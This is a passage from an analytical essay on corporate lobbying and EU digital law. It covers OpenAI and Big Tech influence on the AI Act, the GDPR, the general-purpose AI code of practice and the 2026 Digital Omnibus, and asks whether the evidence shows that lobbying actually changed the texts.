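TIME published OpenAI's paper in June 2023 in its article *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023). Leufer, of Access Now, read the paper as a request to trust OpenAI to regulate itself. Access Now had already warned against this idea in its 2018 guide for lawmakers. Sarah Chander of EDRi said that OpenAI "got what they asked for", according to the International Business Times. OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested its comments and that it supported the EU's aim of safe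 AI (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act*).

Chander had a point about the Parliament's text of that month, which did not treat general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk and set fewer duties for the makers of "foundation models", the large models on which other products are built. Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* notes that OpenAI had supported this separate category. But OpenAI had sent its paper to the Commission and the Council, and three months later the Council adopted the broader rules that OpenAI opposed. The paper alone therefore does not explain why the Parliament's text matched OpenAI's request.

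In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models, which Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) attributed to lobbying. The final Act includes binding rules nonetheless, in Articles 51 to 56:

| Article | Main rule |
|---|---|
| 51 | A model poses "systemic risk" if it has especially powerful capabilities, which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations |
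| 52 | The provider must notify the Commission of such a model and can argue that it poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides |
| 53 | All providers must document their models, inform companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data; many open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties |
| 54 | Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, with an exception for many open-source models |
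| 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack |
| 56 | Providers can use codes of practice to show that they comply |

These rules give companies less control over their own classification than the high-risk exemption does. A provider that thinks its powerful model is harmless has to persuade the Commission, while the provider of a recruitment tool can rely on its own assessment unless an authority intervenes. But most duties for ordinary models are about documents and information. BEUC complained that the deal left products such as virtual assistants "basically unregulated", according to Meyer.

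Companies kept general-purpose models out of the AI Act's high-risk category, but the Act still imposes duties on the models' developers. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint* (2026) presents the company as the first US-based developer to sign the code of practice.

### The rules after the Digital Omnibus

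The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, unlike the data part, is already law. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, the Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the high-risk rules for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028.

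Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that technical standards were missing and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated that month. The slow start of national authorities also supports Massé's 2021 remark that enforcement would matter a lot.

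The law adds a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has been in force since 2 December 2026. The EU needed an amending law because the Act had no quicker procedure for adding a ban, as Access Now had pointed out in 2021.

The high-risk exemption survived with its four conditions and the profiling rule unchanged. The Commission had wanted to abolish registration for exempted systems, but the Parliament and the Council kept it in a shorter form. The original form, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*, required providers to summarise why their system was not high-risk. They no longer have to do this, but the European Commission's *Annex VIII* shows that they must still enter the system's purpose and the condition they rely on.

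A campaign group looking up the reformatting tool could therefore learn that its provider thinks it performs a narrow procedural task, but not why. The provider must still write down its full reasons and give them to the authorities on request. Not publishing them saves the provider little work, but makes the decision harder for outsiders to challenge.

BEUC welcomed the return of registration but thought the package as a whole created "dangerous loopholes". According to Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, the CCIA called the postponement the "bare minimum" and wanted further simplification. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo also thinks the EU regulates high-risk systems too heavily. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and have only bought time.

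For people applying for jobs, the delay may matter more than the exemption. The Act does not apply to most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. The original Act also had this exception, but the postponement gives companies 16 more months to put systems on the market before the rules start. Soares (2026) reported in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, said a hiring system launched before 2 December 2027 might stay outside it indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. But a private employer could keep using the ranking tool after that date without the tool's provider ever meeting the high-risk duties, even though the tool could never have qualified for the exemption.

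## Does the evidence show that lobbying changed the laws?

The criticism of lobbying on the GDPR, the ePrivacy reform and the AI Act combines three claims: companies lobbied heavily, the texts changed in their favour, and the lobbying caused those changes. Budgets, meeting records and lobby papers can prove the first. Testing the second requires comparing successive drafts with what companies asked for. The answer depends on the starting point, because a law can be weaker than its first draft and still much stricter than the law it replaces. Proving the third requires evidence that lawmakers would otherwise have written something else, such as text copied from a company's paper, and reasons to rule out other causes.

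### Budgets and meetings

Lobbyists declare their own budgets in the EU's transparency register. Most published totals come from Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl, which add up the entries and campaign against corporate influence. They found that the whole digital industry spent €97 million a year in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Between 2021 and 2023, the budgets rose by about 16%, the same as EU consumer prices, so nearly all the real growth came later, when the AI Act was almost finished. The number of lobby groups also grew, from the 612 that Corporate Europe Observatory counted in 2021 to 733 in 2025, according to TechCentral.ie (2025).

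Among the largest firms, Meta spends €10 million a year on EU lobbying, Amazon €9 million and Apple €8 million, according to the 2026 figures in Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending*. Large technology companies together spend €73 million, more than banks (€66.7 million) or energy companies (€52 million). This total is not comparable with the €151 million, because LobbyControl's *The EU corporate lobby league 2026* (2026) includes only lobbyists with budgets of at least €1 million. Both sets of figures cover all of a company's EU lobbying, so they do not show how much it spent on any one law.

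Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* reports that senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI that year up to mid-October, 185 of them with industry. The busiest month was March, when the Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk.

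These counts support the first claim, at least for the AI Act. They are weaker evidence of power, since a meeting may not change anything. Industry also includes companies that want opposite things. For instance, publishers want AI developers to disclose which copyrighted works they have used, and the developers do not want to.

### Copied amendments

In 2013, the group OpenDataCity and the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems launched LobbyPlag, a website that compared MEPs' amendments to the GDPR word for word with leaked lobby papers. Open Rights Group's *Data Protection Regulation* reported that between 22% and 26% of the amendments from each of three British MEPs contained lobbyists' text, but warned that the figures were partial. EDRi reported that the Parliament's internal market committee had adopted wording from Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce in its formal opinion.

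Malcolm Harbour, one of the three MEPs, replied that he had "consulted extensively", according to The Independent. Marco Maas, who set up the website, told the newspaper that a German MEP had weakened a provision and had no idea where the wording came from. This is good evidence that lobbying caused the amendment, because an MEP who cannot say where an amendment came from is unlikely to have thought of it independently.

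NGOs supplied text too. In *The Politics of Datafication*, a University of Helsinki doctoral study, Hildén (2019) found that Green and Pirate MEPs copied extensively from EDRi and Bits of Freedom, while MEPs on the right copied from companies. This suggests that many MEPs took text from lobbyists they already agreed with, so the lobbyists provided the wording but perhaps not the opinion behind it.

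Most of the text copied from lobbyists was also dropped before the Parliament adopted its amendments in 2014. In February 2013, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Crowdsourced lobby exposé shows Internet giants have footprints on our data privacy* claimed that MEPs had pasted companies' amendments "directly into the EU's new data protection law", but these were still only proposed changes to a draft. Hildén later ran plagiarism software on the adopted amendments and found little direct overlap with the leaked lobbying papers. The closest match, at 16%, was with EDRi's paper. AmCham's reached 12%, but a manual check found only one passage similar enough to count as copying. However, the software could not detect deletions, which can matter more than additions even when only one word is removed.

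### Tracing requests through the GDPR

Hildén therefore followed ideas as well as wording. The study analyses 64 position papers from the Commission's consultations of 2009 and 2011 and compares them with each institution's draft and the final law. Some requests can be traced all the way through:

| What companies asked for | What the institutions did | Final GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| No general requirement of "explicit" consent | The Commission and Parliament required it; the Council removed it | "Unambiguous" consent is usually enough |
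| Looser rules for pseudonymous data, in which codes replace names | The Parliament partly agreed | No separate category with looser rules |
| Duties that depend on the level of risk | The Council added them | Companies must tell people about a data breach only if the risk is high |
| No binding rule on privacy by default | All three institutions included one | A binding rule |

Businesses sent most of the replies to the consultations, yet the Commission's draft was closer to the position of privacy groups, so access did not guarantee influence there. The Parliament was more open to business until June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Privacy-minded MEPs then found it easier to win support for strict rules, although the companies still had the same money and contacts.

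The Council's draft was the closest to what business wanted, and when the Council and the Parliament had both changed a provision, the Council's version usually prevailed. Hildén concludes that business interests won in many instances. This is strong evidence for the second claim but weaker evidence for the third, because few of the papers that lobbyists sent to the Council have become public, and Hildén accepts that a government and a company can want the same thing for different reasons.

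In *Choosing lobbying sides*, Atikcan and Chalmers (2019) used a new dataset of GDPR lobbying to study why groups supported or opposed the law, and found that companies were divided. A group's main economic sector mattered most in determining its side. Finance and retail firms faced particular costs and had reason to oppose the law, but a large and varied group of firms with greater lobbying resources supported it.

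The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because many businesses wanted one EU law in place of differing national ones, and a company could support the regulation while trying to weaken its rules on consent. *Shifting battlegrounds*, which used machine learning to sort every lobby document from two GDPR consultations by topic, also found that firms' aims changed between the two. Counting companies for and against the GDPR therefore misses much of what they were lobbying about.

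### Lobby papers on the AI Act

Comparable academic work on the AI Act is scarce, and most of the evidence comes from Corporate Europe Observatory. For *Byte by byte* it used freedom of information requests to obtain papers that Google, Microsoft and Meta had sent to the Swedish government during the trilogue. Meta's paper was 134 pages long and imitated the negotiators' four-column table, with "Meta's suggestion" in the last column. On 13 October 2023 Microsoft responded to a plan for separate tiers of AI models, four days before the plan became public.

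The papers show detailed lobbying and inside knowledge, but the companies got only some of what they wanted. Microsoft asked lawmakers to delete references to independent experts, and the final Act does not oblige developers of general-purpose models to hire outside auditors. Google and Microsoft also opposed disclosure of copyrighted training material, and Google wanted negotiators to reject the stricter tier for advanced models. The final Act includes that tier and requires a public summary of training data.

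The NGOs' joint statement on the high-risk exemption named no company, but the papers name Uber and Microsoft. Uber had complained to the Commission that all AI used in employment counted as high-risk, and Microsoft supported the Parliament's exemption but asked for a looser one. The Parliament's own legal service, as well as campaigners, criticised the compromise.

Corporate Europe Observatory sometimes concluded too early that lobbying had succeeded. In *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, it wrote that the "lobby blitz generated the desired results" because the Council and the Parliament had postponed rules for general-purpose AI. The final AI Act included such rules.

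### The code of practice

The code of practice for general-purpose AI is a useful test of lobbying's influence because its drafts appeared within months of each other and companies commented on specific passages. Thirteen independent experts began drafting the voluntary code in September 2024. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, drew on lobby papers and interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous.

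Nearly 400 organisations took part, but only the companies that develop the models could attend special workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. About half of these companies were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. The other 350 or so joined larger meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

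Between the second and third drafts, the text moved towards the companies' position on at least two subjects. The second draft listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the risks that developers of the most powerful models had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for this assessment to become optional, and in the third draft it was. On copyright, the second draft required checks on datasets obtained from others. In the third draft this became "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about them.

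Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any favouritism and said that everyone could take part equally and by the same routes, according to Kroet in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The workshops for model developers make his claim hard to accept, although there was a practical reason to consult the companies that would have to apply the code. Google had complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers.

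The companies also argued that the code went beyond the AI Act. The Act can support either side. It limits "systemic risk" to dangers specific to the most capable models, which may exclude discrimination because much smaller systems can discriminate too. But it also lists harm to fundamental rights among the effects that can make a risk systemic. The experts could therefore have made the change for legal reasons, but the identical requests and the quick change that followed make this one of the best-documented cases of probable influence.

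The final code of July 2025 kept discrimination off the list of risks that developers must always assess. But it contained five measures on copyright, including a commitment to respect website owners' refusals when collecting data online (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the code (EPR, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*), but Meta refused. Companies had also pressed the Commission to delay enforcing the Act, but it declined at the time (IAPP, *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*).

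### Other explanations

Governments also had their own industrial policies. France and Germany resisted binding rules for foundation models in 2023 while hoping that Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha would become European competitors to OpenAI. The German economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly" regulation, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. These policies were themselves tied to lobbying, largely by European start-ups. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German policymakers, including ministers, between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), and the former French digital minister Cédric O advised Mistral and owned shares in it. But the two governments would have had reasons to protect these start-ups even if American companies had not lobbied.

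The competitiveness agenda explains later events better than earlier ones. In a September 2024 report for the Commission, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, blamed Europe's weakness in technology partly on heavy regulation. The report came too late to affect the GDPR, the Council's position on ePrivacy or the original AI Act, but it may well have affected the code and the Digital Omnibus. In February 2025, before the third draft of the code, the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". Meta and Google had criticised the code a week earlier, so both the agenda and the companies may have contributed.

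According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl attribute the Digital Omnibus largely to technology companies and say that the Commission adopted the companies' main messages. Similar messages are weak evidence of influence, because many people in Brussels were calling for simpler rules after Draghi's report and did not need a company to suggest it. A request for a particular sentence that then appears in a draft is much stronger evidence.

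Governments' security interests account for changes that companies did not need. Massé attributes the ePrivacy delay to governments wanting to keep data retention possible, which fits what happened with the GDPR, where EDRi counted 48 exceptions for member states in the Council's draft. Multinational companies had wanted uniform rules, so these exceptions went against one of their main aims. Governments also obtained exceptions for the police in the AI Act, whose first draft already excluded military uses.

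Some changes corrected real faults. The Commission's GDPR draft gave organisations 24 hours to report a data breach to the authorities, and the final law gives them 72. EDRi had itself proposed 72 hours, while the industry papers that Hildén examined preferred no fixed deadline, so the change is not clear evidence of a concession to business. Lawmakers added general-purpose AI to the AI Act late and left its rules vague. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), this was one reason for having a code of practice. The vagueness also gave companies more to lobby about.

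### Where companies lost

Companies failed to prevent the GDPR, and its maximum fine doubled from 2% of worldwide turnover in the Commission's draft to 4% in the final law. More than 100 participants in the 2011 consultation commented on the right to be forgotten, often negatively, but the final law kept it. On 26 October 2017 the Parliament voted by 318 to 280 to start negotiations on its strict version of the ePrivacy Regulation, despite the campaign against it. Companies also failed to keep binding rules for general-purpose models out of the AI Act.

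Such defeats are common in EU lawmaking. Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall studied 70 laws the Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010 and the positions of more than 1,000 interest groups. *Interest Group Success in the European Union* found that business was less successful overall than citizen groups. In *When and why does business lose*, they argue that this is because most Commission proposals become law, so companies that prefer the existing rules can often only limit their losses. Hildén disagrees with calling this losing, since a company that weakens a law it could not stop has still influenced it.

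Dür and colleagues also found that business does better when a proposal causes little conflict or the Parliament has a limited role. The ePrivacy Regulation caused a lot of conflict and the Parliament had full powers, yet its strict version never became law because it also needed the Council's agreement.
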